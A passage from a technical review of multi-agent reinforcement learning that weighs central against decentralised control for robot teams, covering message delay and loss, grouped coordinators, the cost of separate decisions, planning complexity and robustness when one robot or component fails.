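An agent requests messages only from teammates whose predicted score is positive. Senders also include a forecast of their own next observations, so that the message is less out of date when it arrives. In the experiments, forecasts worked best when they extended as far ahead as the longest delay. Forecasts twice that long did worse, presumably because errors built up.

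In a StarCraft battle with one scout and ten attackers, CDCMA won 92% of games with the mildest mix of message delays and 73% with the harshest. TGCNet, the next-best method in both cases, won 66% and 45%. Two other methods, designed for messages without delay, won no games under the harshest delays. But every message eventually arrived in these tests, and Gao and colleagues leave lost messages to future work.

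### Losses that come all at once

Most of these experiments delete each message independently of the others, which is a poor model of a broken access point. Suppose ten robots exchange messages directly and each message has a 90% chance of getting lost. A robot receives nothing from its nine teammates in $0.9^9$, or about 39%, of steps, and the probability of this happening ten steps in a row is $0.9^{90}$, less than one in ten thousand. So even at this loss rate, each robot almost always receives a message within ten steps. When an access point fails, every robot that relies on it receives nothing until someone repairs it, much as all the cars in San Francisco lost timely help at once.

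*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) makes a similar criticism of methods that assume one kind of message loss. It models each link as a function of the situation, so whether a message gets through can depend on, for example, the distance between two robots. Message dropout is the special case in which the situation has no effect. During training, the agents receive extra reward when their actions depend on messages that arrive intact and lose reward when their actions depend on damaged ones.

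Some evidence suggests that moderately clustered losses are manageable. Hu, Yao and colleagues also tested Herald on links that failed in bursts, with gaps about 1.4 times as long as independent losses would produce at the same overall loss rate. A version trained only on independent losses still worked. At 90% loss, however, those gaps last about 14 steps, far short of an outage that lasts minutes. Kafadar and colleagues' condition with no messages at all comes closest to testing a total outage, and there even the improved predictor scored clearly worse than it did with full communication.

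How a robot plans matters as well as how it predicts. In *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026), each robot plans a short sequence of moves and revises it when messages arrive. The robots trained without message loss, yet in runs with four robots their success rate fell smoothly as loss increased. In an example with 95% loss, only one of the robots completed its task. A short plan gives a robot something sensible to do during a brief gap in communication, as do the moves that Cao's central planner sends in advance.

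*EgoSwarm* (2026) tested message loss and delay together. A robot swarm that had learned from demonstrations by groups of people completed 72.2% of its trials under normal conditions, and 66.7% when 30% of messages were lost and the rest were delayed by an extra 100 milliseconds. With 30 trials for each of three tasks, the difference is only five trials out of 90, too few to show how much the loss and delay reduced performance.

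### Groups with their own coordinators

Hybrid execution keeps every decision on board and makes the information optional. The other main form of mixed control keeps coordinators but gives each one only part of the team, so that a lost message between groups does not stop anybody. *Hybrid Centralized Distributed Control for Lifelong MAPF over Wireless Connections* (2026) combines central and distributed control for robots finding paths over radio links. Sun and colleagues give a fuller account for warehouses, with robots divided into fixed groups. At every step, each group's coordinator does the following:

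1. It sends the other groups its robots' positions and most recent moves.
2. If another group's message is missing, a recurrent network estimates it from earlier ones.
3. A first policy condenses everything known about the other groups, together with the group's own positions and destinations, into a reference signal. This is one item from a short fixed list, and the items have no meaning until training gives them one.
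4. A second policy picks the joint action for the group. It receives the group's own positions and destinations and the reference signal, but no direct information about other groups.
5. A safety filter checks the joint action one step ahead. It forbids two robots in one cell, two robots swapping cells, and any move into a cell that a robot from another group could reach in the same step. If the action fails, the filter searches for a safe alternative that changes as few robots' moves as possible.

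The reference signal limits how much a bad message can do. Sun and colleagues prove that the information passing from other groups to the second policy is at most the logarithm of the number of possible signals. With eight signals, the limit would be three bits per step, however long or wrong the messages were. More possible signals would let through more useful information, but also more errors.

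The filter's protection is weaker under message loss. It rules out collisions between groups only if it has the other robots' true positions, and when messages are missing it has to use the predicted ones. It also searches a limited number of alternatives. For a group of 25 robots, there are

$$1 + 25 \times 4 + \binom{25}{2} \times 4^2 = 4{,}901$$

joint actions that change at most two robots' moves, and the experiments allowed the filter to examine 500. It seldom needed that many, since the average search took fewer than 36 attempts in every team size that Sun and colleagues report.

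The simulated teams were each divided into four groups for training and testing. With 20% of the messages between groups missing, teams of 40 to 100 robots had no collisions in 100 test episodes for each team size, and the filter changed between 3.5% and 7.9% of the robots' moves. In teams of 40 and 60 robots, with 20%, 40% or 60% of messages missing, a larger share of robots reached their destinations than with IC3Net, a system in which agents learn when to communicate. Ungrouped robots that all shared information with one another learned reasonably well in teams of 20 and 40, but fell far behind the grouped team with 60.

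This is decent evidence that groups beat fully separate learners as teams grow, but the comparison did not include a single dispatcher, so it does not show that groups beat one. The collision figures cover only the lowest loss rate, and each team was tested at the same loss rate it trained with, so it's unclear how a team would cope with a much worse network than its designers expected.

### What smaller groups cost

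The number of groups determines where a team falls between central and separate control. For 100 robots in ten groups, the earlier formula $N(Z-1)$ gives at most 900 units of information between groups per step, compared with 9,900 when every robot informs every other. Robots also report to their coordinators and receive moves back, which adds about 200 messages however the robots are grouped.

More groups mean more messages, but fewer robots stop when one coordinator fails. In the last column of the table, each coordinator is assumed to work 99.5% of the time, like the earlier dispatcher, and to fail independently of the others.

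| 100 robots in | Units between groups per step | Robots stopped by one coordinator's failure | Hours per year with at least one group stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 group | 0 | 100 | 44 |
| 4 groups | 300 | 25 | 174 |
| 10 groups | 900 | 10 | 428 |
| 100 groups of one | 9,900 | 1 | No separate coordinators |

After the dispatcher is split, an average robot therefore still stands idle for 44 hours a year because of its coordinator. The split replaces rare stoppages of the whole warehouse with frequent stoppages of part of it, which is an improvement only if the other groups can work around the stopped robots.

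Sun and colleagues assume away part of this problem. In their model, messages disappear only between groups, and each coordinator always has the current position of every robot in its own group. But they fix the groups without regard to where the robots are, so a coordinator may have to reach robots at opposite ends of the building. There is no obvious reason why its links should be more reliable than those between groups. Each coordinator is also a single point of failure for its group, because the robots have no policy of their own to use if it or its radio stops working. The predictor doesn't help, because it estimates only what other groups are doing.

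One way to close the gap would be to give each robot a simple policy of its own, much as in hybrid execution, to use when it loses contact with its coordinator. Another would be to let a neighbouring coordinator take over the stranded robots. The neighbour would need a working link to those robots and enough computing power to plan for both groups. Sun and colleagues list changeable groups as future work.

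## What separate decisions lose, and what central planning costs

When a team has no single coordinator, its agents decide without full knowledge of what the others see and do. The team may therefore do worse than a perfectly coordinated one, even when every robot and communication link works. The case for a coordinator depends on how large this loss is and whether the computation needed to avoid it is feasible.

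### Measuring the loss on a small system

Bhustali and colleagues define the price of decentralisation as the extra cost of separate decisions, as a share of the lowest cost a central controller can reach:

$$\Delta_{\text{dec}} = \frac{C_{\text{dec}} - C^*}{C^*} \times 100\%.$$

Here $C_{\text{dec}}$ is the expected cost under the separate policies and $C^*$ is the expected cost under the best central policy. Researchers can compute $C^*$ only for very small systems. Earlier tests of trained maintenance teams went up to 100 components but compared them only with hand-written rules, which may be far from optimal.

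The test system has four components that wear out, each with its own agent. A component is undamaged, badly damaged or failed, and at every step its agent does nothing, inspects it or repairs it. Repairs cost 50, 30, 80 and 90 for the four components, inspections cost between 3 and 8, and starting work adds 4. The team also pays 750 times the probability that the whole system is down. Inspections can give wrong results. Between inspections, an agent updates its estimate of the damage from the known rate of wear.

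The system comes in four versions, which differ in how many of its four components must work. The version that needs all four fails as soon as one component does, while the version that needs only one keeps working until all four have failed.

To estimate $C^*$, Bhustali and colleagues used SARSOP, a planning program that combines the information about all four components and chooses all four actions together. SARSOP also calculates a range for the lowest possible cost, but in every version it reached its 48-hour limit before the range narrowed to one value. In the version where one working component is enough, SARSOP's policy costs 50.4 and the lower end of the range is 43.7. A better central policy may therefore exist, so the true price may be higher than the measured one.

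They then trained nine learning algorithms ten times each and kept each one's best run. Two of the nine choose one of the 81 joint actions, and the other seven choose each agent's action separately. The table shows how much more each group cost than SARSOP's policy. The tuned rule is the best version of a simple routine that inspects the riskiest components at fixed intervals and repairs those with enough damage.

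| Components that must work | Cost of SARSOP's policy | Two joint learners | Seven separate methods, average | Best separate method | Tuned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 747.5 | 0.3–0.4% | 0.3% | About zero | 22% |
| Three | 303.9 | 2.6–2.9% | 2.2% | 1.7% | 18% |
| Two | 138.6 | 2.2–3.7% | 5.6% | 4.1% | 15% |
| One | 50.4 | 0.8–1.0% | 10.3% | 6.3% | 39% |

The loss from making decisions separately rises steadily with redundancy, the number of components the system can do without. The same trend appeared in systems of two and three components, and in versions with a smaller penalty for failure or no charge for starting work.

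Part of the measured loss comes from learning error. When three components had to work, the joint learners did slightly worse than the average separate method, so separate decisions account for none of that loss. When one working component was enough, the joint learners came within 1% of SARSOP, so separate decisions account for most of the 10.3% loss.

The percentages also exaggerate the trend, because a system with more spare parts costs much less to run. The separate methods overspent by an average of 2.0, 6.6, 7.8 and 5.2 cost units when the system required four, three, two and one components, respectively.

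The next table shows all nine algorithms in the version where one working component is enough. "Middle run" means the median of the ten runs.

| Algorithm | Information behind each choice | How it chooses | Best run | Middle run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | All four components | Jointly | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| JAC | All four components | Jointly | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| IACC | Own component | Separately | 6.3% | 10.1% |
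| DCMAC | All four components | Separately | 6.8% | 7.0% |
| MAPPO | Own component | Separately | 7.4% | 12.6% |
| IPPO | Own component | Separately | 8.6% | 10.9% |
| QMIX | Own component | Separately | 12.5% | 19.6% |
| IAC | Own component | Separately | 14.9% | 30.8% |
| VDN | Own component | Separately | 15.4% | 20.4% |

The 10.3% figure averages the best runs of the last seven. Their middle runs lose about 16% on average. The lower figure is fair for an operator who can train ten teams in a simulator and install the best one, but an operator who trains only once should expect the higher loss.

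The best run of every separate method beat the tuned rule in all four versions, which is good evidence that trained separate policies are worth having. But two of the ten runs of IAC, which trains each agent with its own critic and no information from the others, each had a cost of about 222, more than three times the rule's.

### Who does the repair?

Bhustali and colleagues use a one-step game to explain the effect of redundancy. Two components have failed, and each agent either repairs its own or does nothing. Suppose the repairs cost 50 and 30, and a system that stays down costs 240.

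| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Cost if one component is enough | Cost if both must work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Does nothing | 240 | 240 |
| Does nothing | Repairs | 30 | 270 |
| Repairs | Does nothing | 50 | 290 |
| Repairs | Repairs | 80 | 80 |

If both components must work, both agents should repair. If one is enough, only agent 2 should, because its repair is cheaper. But an agent that learns the value of its own action averages over what the other might do. When one component is enough and the other agent repairs half the time, the team pays 65 on average if agent 1 repairs and 135 if it does nothing, so repairing saves 70. The same calculation for agent 2 gives a saving of 90. Both agents therefore repair, and the team pays 80 instead of 30.

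When both components must work, the average costs differ, but the savings are still 70 and 90. An agent that judges its actions by these averages therefore behaves the same way in both systems, but that behaviour is beneficial in only one of them.

This is how value factorisation fails here. If training gives the four outcomes equal weight, VDN learns exactly these savings. QMIX's closest fit assigns the same value to all three outcomes with at least one repair, and both agents still repair.

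Agents that adapt to each other's current behaviour can avoid the double repair, because agent 1 does better by stopping once agent 2 repairs more than about 79% of the time. But they can also settle into a pattern where agent 1, whose repairs cost more, repairs every time. Agent 2 would then only add a cost of 30 by joining in, and agent 1 would leave the system down by stopping. The team pays 50 instead of 30, and neither agent can reduce that cost by changing its behaviour alone.

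The four-component system adds a second difficulty because the agents cannot see each other's components. SARSOP's policy maintains the two components that are cheapest to repair, lets the other two fail, and uses inspections to time its repairs. In IACC's best run, agents 1 and 2 maintain the same two components, but each repairs on a fixed five-step cycle without inspecting. Their cycles are three steps apart, so the two components are rarely in poor condition together. This arrangement is sensible for agents that cannot share information, but they sometimes pay for a repair that an agent able to see both components would have postponed.

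### Dead ends in learning

A team can settle on the wrong plan even if every agent sees everything. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, give an example with two agents that each choose action a or b. The team scores 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 otherwise. If agent 1 chooses a with probability $p$ and agent 2 with probability $q$, the expected score is

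$$J = 2pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

The score changes with $p$ at the rate $3q - 1$. This rate is negative when agent 2 chooses $a$ less than a third of the time, so agent 1 learns to choose $b$, which makes $a$ worse for agent 2. If both agents start with a probability of choosing $a$ below one third, both learn to choose $b$, and the score settles at 1.

A central learner instead assigns a probability $x$ to each of the four joint actions. Its expected score, $2x_{aa} + x_{bb}$, is linear in these probabilities, so moving probability towards the best joint action always raises the score, and the learner cannot get stuck at a worse one.

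Zhang and colleagues prove that a large enough bonus for unpredictable behaviour, called entropy regularisation, removes such dead ends. But the bonus also changes the agents' objective. In this example, a weight of 0.75 on the bonus is enough to leave a single peak, where each agent still picks b about 9% of the time and the team scores about 1.66 instead of 2. The agents can recover the full 2 by always taking their most likely action after training, but this isn't guaranteed to work in harder tasks.

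A second example involves hidden information. An agent presses a left or a right button to control a machine it cannot see, and it earns 1 whenever the machine is in its left or right position. The matching button keeps the machine there, and the other button sends it to the middle. From the middle, either button sends it to that button's side. An agent that presses each button half the time earns two thirds on average. Learning can stop there because the slope of the score is zero, although pressing left a quarter of the time would earn 10/13, or 0.77. This obstacle is weaker than the one in the first example, because an even split is the worst the agent can do and any small random change in its policy would restart learning. In the first example, small changes near b and b lead back to b and b.

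### Testing for rare failures

A team may also coordinate well in most situations and badly in a few. In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) trained teams on four simulated tasks, such as covering landmarks without colliding, and ran 25,000 episodes per environment from random starting positions. Teams with centralised training failed in 0.0% to 4.7% of episodes, and teams with decentralised training in 0.0% to 5.6%.

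These similar figures are weak evidence about coordinators, because no team in the test had a central one. "Centralised" here means that the agents trained one shared network, and each still acted on its own observation. Training lengths also differed, with 100 million steps for the shared networks and 100,000 for the separate ones, yet the separately trained teams had the better average return, at about −32 against −55.

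The definition of failure is also a problem. An episode failed if its return was more than two standard deviations below that team's own average. If returns follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of episodes fail however good the team is, and a team that always does badly can have a very low failure rate.

A low return does not prove that the agents miscoordinated, since one agent may have played badly. Gross and colleagues compared collision rates in a task with two agents and two landmarks. The separately trained pair collided in 47.6% of its low-return episodes and 21.7% of its other episodes. The pair with a shared network collided in 22.1% and 15.9%, respectively. Low returns are therefore a rough sign of poor coordination, and a less reliable one for teams that share a network.

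The paper's more useful result is a way to find bad cases while running fewer episodes. Agents that share a reward should predict similar returns from the same starting position. The method, DisQ, compares their predictions and runs only the episodes in which they differ most. In a task where one agent directs another to a landmark, with the agents trained separately, DisQ combined with a search for difficult starts found low-return episodes in 22.7% of its runs, compared with 5% for random starts. It did not help in a game where a knight and a wizard fight zombies, because the agents' predictions never differed much in 63% to 85% of the failures.

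### The size of a joint decision

A coordinator that compares complete joint actions avoids most of these dead ends, but the number of joint actions soon becomes too large to compare them all. The ten warehouse robots, with five actions each, have 9,765,625 joint actions, whereas scoring each robot's actions separately takes only 50 outputs. With 64 units before the output layer, as in several of the networks that Bhustali and colleagues trained, that layer needs about 625 million weights to score joint actions and 3,200 to score separate ones. An eleventh robot multiplies the first number by five and adds 320 to the second.

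The learner must also try enough joint actions to find the good ones. Most algorithms in the maintenance test trained for 2.5 million steps. In that many steps, ten robots could try only about a quarter of their joint actions once each, in whatever situation they were in at the time. The maintenance system had 81 joint actions, compared with 12 separate outputs. With 100 components, it would have about $5 \times 10^{47}$ joint actions, compared with 300 separate outputs.

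Choosing actions jointly also does not guarantee the best result. In four of JAC's ten runs with one component required, the team's costs were about 7% higher than SARSOP's and roughly equal to DCMAC's. In the worst run, the policy maintained only component 2, the cheapest to repair.

In *To Centralize or Decentralize?*, Agrawal, Won and colleagues trained a centralised and a decentralised system to schedule jobs and steer mobile robots on a shop floor. The decentralised system reached a high-performing policy with much less training, but the centralised one learned more steadily, and its results depended less on where the robots started.

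Planners that search for routes instead of learning a joint policy avoid listing every joint action. Cao's warehouse planner, for example, plans jointly only for small groups of robots that would otherwise block one another. This is possible when designers know in advance which robots interact, as they usually do from the robots' positions on a floor, but it is harder when the interactions have to be learned.

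### Why private observations make exact planning harder

Separate control reduces the work at each tick, but it makes the best plan much harder to find beforehand. Suppose two robots each choose from five moves, receive one of two possible observations after each move, and act for three ticks. A robot's record of observations can take seven forms: one before its first move, two before its second and four before its third. A policy assigns one of the five moves to each form, so each robot has $5^7 = 78{,}125$ policies, and the pair has about 6.1 billion combinations. A fourth tick raises that to about $9 \times 10^{20}$.

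A dispatcher that receives both robots' observations has even more possible policies, because it assigns one of 25 joint moves to each of 21 records. But it can find the best policy without comparing whole policies. It finds the best joint move for each possible record at the last tick, then works backwards, which takes only $21 \times 25 = 525$ comparisons. This method doesn't work for separate robots. Robot 1 can't see which record robot 2 has, so its best move after one record depends on what robot 2 would do after several different ones. Changing one entry in one robot's policy can change the best choice for many entries in the other's.

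*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proves that this difficulty is fundamental in the worst case, for plans with fewer steps than the problem has states. A problem is "complete" for a complexity class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

| Who decides | Complexity class | What it means for exact planning |
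|---|---|---|
| One controller that sees the full state | P-complete | An algorithm can finish in polynomial time |
| One controller with incomplete information | PSPACE-complete | Probably no polynomial algorithm; known methods take exponential time |
| Two or more agents with separate observations | NEXP-complete | Certainly no polynomial algorithm; probably doubly exponential time |

The proof turns a puzzle into a planning problem. The puzzle is to decide whether a square board of a given size can be filled with given types of tile, under rules for which types may lie next to each other. In the planning version, the environment picks two board positions at random and tells each agent one of them. Each agent names a type of tile for its position. The team loses a point if the answers break a rule, for example if both agents have the same position but name different types.

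Neither agent knows the other's position, so they can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if both follow the same complete, legal tiling. Finding the best policies is therefore at least as hard as solving the puzzle, and a few digits can specify an enormous board. A central controller that received both positions would only need to choose two tiles that fit together.

In a longer paper with the same title, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved that planning stays this hard for two agents even when their observations together always reveal the full state. The difficulty comes from dividing that information between the agents.

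These results describe the hardest cases, and real warehouses may be much easier. They also assume a problem description that lists every joint action, so the central planner still has to handle all 9.8 million of them. If the task has no final step, no algorithm can solve every case exactly, but this is also true of a single controller with incomplete information, so it is not a reason to prefer either arrangement.

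*Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (Peralez, Delage and colleagues, 2024) reduces the computation by planning for the agents one after another, although they still move at the same time when they carry out the plan. This cuts the time for a central step, updating the plan's estimated value, from doubly exponential to polynomial. The plan is longer, because one time step for ten robots becomes ten planning steps. The method makes more problems solvable, but the worst-case result still holds.

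Separate control does most of its computing once, before deployment, after which each robot chooses among five moves. A dispatcher has to collect observations and choose moves for the whole team at every tick while the warehouse runs.

### One central network with separate outputs

A central network can avoid the 9.8 million outputs by taking in all ten histories and producing 50 numbers, five for each robot. The dispatcher then picks each robot's move using that robot's five. In principle this loses nothing, because a single controller always has a best policy that makes no random choices, and such a policy consists of ten separate rules that all use the same information.

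The loss arises during training, when the network samples each robot's move independently, so robot 3's move cannot depend on the one just drawn for robot 7. Training then evaluates a change in one robot's behaviour against the others' current behaviour, as it would with separate agents, and gets stuck at the same poor solutions. In the example from Zhang and colleagues, both agents observe everything and still get stuck.

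DCMAC is a network of this kind, with 12 outputs instead of 81. In the Climb Game, it always settled on the safer pair of actions, which scores 7, instead of the pair that scores 11. In the four-component system with one component required, its best run lost 6.8%, slightly more than the best run of IACC, whose agents see only their own components. Seeing everything did make DCMAC more dependable, as its ten runs lost between 6.8% and 7.5%, whereas IACC's lost between 6.3% and 16.3%.

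The Multi-Agent Transformer uses a third design, which keeps more of the dependence between robots by choosing their moves in order. In the example with actions a and b, agent 2 would learn to match whatever agent 1 had chosen, so agent 1 would compare a score of 2 with a score of 1. With ten robots, this takes ten small choices per tick instead of one choice among all combinations of their moves. But the team still needs the dispatcher, or very fast links, at every tick.

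### Which tasks have a large gap

Separate control can do almost as well as central control if agents affect each other only through a shared total. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) tests seven agents whose actions change only their own states, but which must together respect one limit. The agents coordinate through a single number that works like a price on the limit. In one version, each agent reaches its own value of this number by exchanging estimates with others. In the other, a central program with perfect information sets it for everyone. The separate version's cost was only about 0.09% higher. Both versions used the same trained policies, so the comparison measures only the loss from having agents agree on the price themselves. It doesn't cover tasks where agents get in each other's way.

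The maintenance results suggest more generally that separate agents do well when the action that works best with a typical partner is also the agent's part in the best joint plan. Repairing meets this condition when every component must work, although its value still depends on the partner, but not when one component is enough, because then several agents can do the same job and only one of them should. The gap between separate and central control also tends to be large when a single agent departing from the best plan causes a heavy loss, as in the Climb Game, because agents that are still learning then avoid that plan. The gap grows further if the right choice depends on something only one agent can see, such as the pallet behind the left door, and that agent can't tell the others in time.

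How the gap changes with team size is unknown. Bhustali and colleagues measured it only for systems of up to four components, because SARSOP could not handle more. A larger team may offer more substitutes for each job, which would widen the gap, or its members may be further apart and interact less, which would narrow it. Designers can measure the gap on a small version of their own task, but the percentage may not hold for the full-size team.

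In a warehouse, separate decisions should lose little compared with central planning when a robot is driving down an open aisle, and more when choosing which of ten robots fetches a load or which goes first at a crossing. Amazon already divides the work between its central server and its drive units along these lines.

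## What happens when one member of the team breaks

The comparisons so far assumed that every member of the team works. Advocates of separate control expect it to do better when one member breaks, because the others depend less on that member. Two studies that deliberately broke a member reached opposite results. Zhao, Rantala and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Local Observations for Robust Robot Learning*, found that separate controllers coped best with a disabled robot arm. Gagliardi and Seminara (2025), in *Learning to crawl*, found that central control coped best with a faulty sucker on a simulated crawling machine. Both studies treat the parts of one machine as a team, which allows a direct comparison because the same machine can run under either kind of control.

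### A mobile robot with a disabled arm

Zhao and colleagues used a wheeled base with a jointed arm mounted on it. The task was to bring the tip of the arm to a target point. They trained three controllers in a simulator:

- a central controller, in which one network receives readings from the whole robot and moves both parts;
- separate controllers with full observations, in which the base and the arm each have a network, and both networks receive readings from the whole robot;
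- separate controllers with local observations, in which each network receives only local readings.

They then installed the controllers on a real robot without further training and tried three target points in each of three conditions.

| Condition | Central | Separate, full observations | Separate, local observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | Gets closest to the target | Slightly less close | Nearly as close |
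| Arm disabled | Fairly stable, but ends further away | Moves away from the target every time | Gets closest |
| Arm disabled and displaced | Fails to settle in some trials | Fails | Succeeds |

"Displaced" means the arm started in a position that never occurred in training. A second simulator, with ten runs per target and small changes in the target's position, gave the same pattern.

The likely explanation is that all three controllers were trained only on a robot with a working arm. An arm that stays still when commanded to move produces readings that never occurred in training, and a network's output for unfamiliar input can be badly wrong. In the central controller, the network that receives those readings also drives the base, so a fault in the arm can send the base the wrong way. A base network that doesn't receive the arm's readings gets much the same input as before and keeps driving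 towards the target. *Decentralized Motor Skill Learning for Complex Robotic Systems* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in walking robots, where unusual readings from one motor can disturb all the others through the network they share.

The evidence comes from one robot and three targets. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet know which robots the finding applies to, or how a designer should choose what each controller observes. The task also suits separate control, because the base still has to carry the arm to the target when the arm stops, so its job hardly changes.

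### Why observations matter more than the number of networks

Zhao and colleagues support their explanation with a proof that central and separate training coincide under four assumptions:

1. Every agent observes the full state.
2. The central policy picks each part's action independently, so the probability of a joint action is the product $\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid s) = \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid s)$.
3. Each separate policy uses the same kind of probability distribution as the matching part of the central policy.
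4. All agents share one reward and estimate the advantage, $A$, in the same way.

Training by policy gradients shifts the central policy in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log \pi(\mathbf{a} \mid s)\, A(s, \mathbf{a})\right].$$

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so this equals

$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid s)\, A(s, \mathbf{a})\right],$$

and each term is the update that a separate agent would make. Splitting the controller therefore changes nothing by itself, and the remaining difference is what each part observes. The result also fits the earlier finding that a central network with separate outputs can get stuck at the same poor solutions as separate agents.

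According to the proof, the central controller and the separate controllers with full observations should learn alike. When the arm was disabled in the experiment, however, the separate controllers drove away from the target while the central controller stayed fairly stable. The proof assumes that each part's policy has its own parameters, whereas a single network usually shares its inner layers among all its outputs. Zhao and colleagues suggest that two networks that each take in the whole state need more training data. The comparison between the two separate arrangements, which differ only in their observations, is therefore the clearest support for their explanation.

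Zhao and colleagues tested whether limiting agents to local observations makes a healthy team much worse, using two simulated tasks. In one, agents had to cover landmarks, and each observed between two and eight of its nearest neighbours. In the other, agents chased targets with shorter or longer ranges of sight. Performance was similar across all these settings. In theory, an agent's observations are sufficient if they predict both the reward and the agent's own next observations as well as the full history would. The maintenance agents of Bhustali and colleagues had less information than that, and their team performed worse as a result.

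### How far a disturbance can travel

Zhao and colleagues also derive a limit on how much a distant disturbance can harm an agent. They model the team as a network in which each agent's next state depends only on its own action, its own current state and the current states of its neighbours. Each agent chooses its actions based on its own state and earns its own reward, between 0 and $\bar{r}$ per step.

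A disturbance in such a network spreads by one link per step. If it starts more than $\kappa$ links from agent $i$, nothing changes for agent $i$ during the first $\kappa$ steps. After that, the agent could lose up to $\bar{r}$ at every step. With a discount of $\gamma$ on later rewards, its total loss is at most

$$\sum_{t=\kappa+1}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \bar{r} = \frac{\bar{r}\,\gamma^{\kappa+1}}{1-\gamma}.$$

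If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the largest reward per step is 1, an agent's total discounted reward is at most 10. A disturbance more than ten links away can reduce that total by at most 3.1, and one more than 20 links away by at most 1.1. A network that receives every agent's readings removes this protection, because it makes every agent a neighbour of every other.

The bound is weak for the robot in the experiment because the arm is directly attached to the base, so $\kappa$ is 0 and the limit is 9 out of a possible 10. Zhao and colleagues state the same bound for the team's average reward, but that step of the proof applies agent $i$'s limit to every agent, including those right next to the disturbance. It is safer to treat the result as a guarantee for individual agents far from the disturbance.

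### A crawler with a faulty sucker

Gagliardi and Seminara simulated a crawler loosely inspired by the octopus, with twelve suckers in a row joined by springs. A wave of contraction, which the suckers cannot influence, runs along the body from tail to head. At each step, each sucker either grips the ground or lets go. The only information available is whether each spring is compressed or stretched. If the suckers grip at random, the crawler makes no progress on average.

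The suckers learned when to grip by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that fills a table with the expected reward of each action in each state. The reward was mainly the speed of the whole body. The table grows with the number of suckers under one controller. A sucker that decides for itself in the middle of the body has two adjacent springs, so its table has four states and two actions, or eight entries. A single control centre for all 12 suckers has $2^{11}$ combinations of spring states and $2^{12}$ combinations of grips, or about 8.4 million entries. If two centres control six suckers each, each table has only $2^5 \times 2^6 = 2{,}048$ entries.

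After training, Gagliardi and Seminara made suckers fail without letting the crawler learn further. In one test, they picked a random sucker at every step and made it grip or let go at random. In the other, the same sucker failed throughout, and the sucker at the head mattered most.

| Who controls the 12 suckers | Table entries | Speed with no faults | Speed lost with one random failure per step | Speed lost if the head sucker keeps failing |
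|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each sucker separately | 88 in total | 100 | About 20% | Up to 60% |
| Two centres | 2,048 each | Almost as fast as one centre | Under 10% | Under 20% |
| One centre | 8.4 million | About 117 | Under 10% | Far less than with separate suckers |

The speeds are relative to separate suckers that each learned their own table. With one random failure per step, the crawler with a single centre would still have a relative speed of about 105 or more, faster than separate suckers with no faults.

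A sucker that controls itself does the same thing whenever its own two springs are in the same state. Under central control, each sucker's action depends on all the springs, so the other suckers can respond when one malfunctions. The central controller also had more good policies to choose from. In 500 rounds of learning after its performance levelled off, it arrived at its best policy 116 times, and in the other 384 rounds its policies were only slightly slower. Suckers that controlled themselves found fewer alternatives, some of which barely moved the crawler.

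With 15 suckers, the single centre was already slightly slower than three centres, and with more than 15 its training failed. Separate suckers with individual tables also failed to learn beyond 15. Suckers that shared one table learned easily at any size, but with 12 suckers the single centre was about 30% faster than they were. Partly centralised control gave nearly all the speed and resilience for a small share of the computation, so the crawler results favour groups with their own coordinators over a single coordinator.

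The random fault was also fairly mild. With only two possible actions, a sucker that acts at random takes the right one half the time. A different sucker failed at each step, and the information from the springs stayed accurate. The crawler had also experienced random gripping during training, because Q-learning tries random actions.

### Insulation and compensation

The two results are consistent because the healthy parts needed different things after the fault. The mobile robot's base could do its job without the arm's readings, which misled a network that received them. It needed insulation, meaning that a fault in one part cannot change the inputs of the others. The healthy suckers had to compensate for the faulty one by changing their grip, which requires information about the rest of the body. Local observations provide insulation by leaving out that information, so they make compensation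 harder.

The faults also differed. The disabled arm fed unfamiliar observations to the network, while the faulty sucker took wrong actions but left the observations accurate. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran more than 82,000 experiments with 13 kinds of disturbance and found that policies that withstood noise in every agent's actions could still fail when noise affected a single agent's observations. A result about one kind of fault is therefore weak evidence about another, even for the same team.

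Guo and colleagues found both needs within one robot. Their method, DEMOS, lets training decide which limbs should be connected:

1. Each limb has its own network, which receives only that limb's readings but can send commands to every motor. A motor follows the sum of the commands it receives.
2. Training rewards good walking and applies a small penalty to commands that a limb sends to motors outside it. Only connections that improve the walking are worth the penalty.
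3. After training, the designers delete the connections that remain weak.

After training, the only strong connections between a simulated humanoid's limbs were those between its two legs. A stuck or noisy motor in the left arm then had almost no effect on walking, while a robot with one central network quickly got worse. Large faults in a leg still made the humanoid fail, because it cannot walk on one leg. A four-legged robot kept all the connections between its legs, but training had made them as weak as good walking allowed. With a faulty motor in one leg, it therefore lost less performance than the centrally controlled version.

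When Guo and colleagues cut every connection by training each limb as a separate agent with MAPPO, the robots walked less well even without faults. But decentralisation does not always make walking worse. In *Decentralized Deep Reinforcement Learning for a Distributed and Adaptive Locomotion Controller* (2020), a six-legged robot with decentralised leg controllers walked significantly faster than one with a central controller.

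A warehouse team also needs to ignore a robot's false readings and respond when a robot breaks down. If robot 7's position sensor fails and reports that the robot is outside the building, the other nine should ignore the report. If robot 7 breaks down while carrying a load, somebody has to fetch the load, and the other robots need to know that. A central dispatcher can arrange the pickup easily, but if it runs a single network on all ten robots' readings, the false position may disturb all ten robots' moves. Discarding impossible readings before they reach the network would give some protection.

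### Practising with broken teammates

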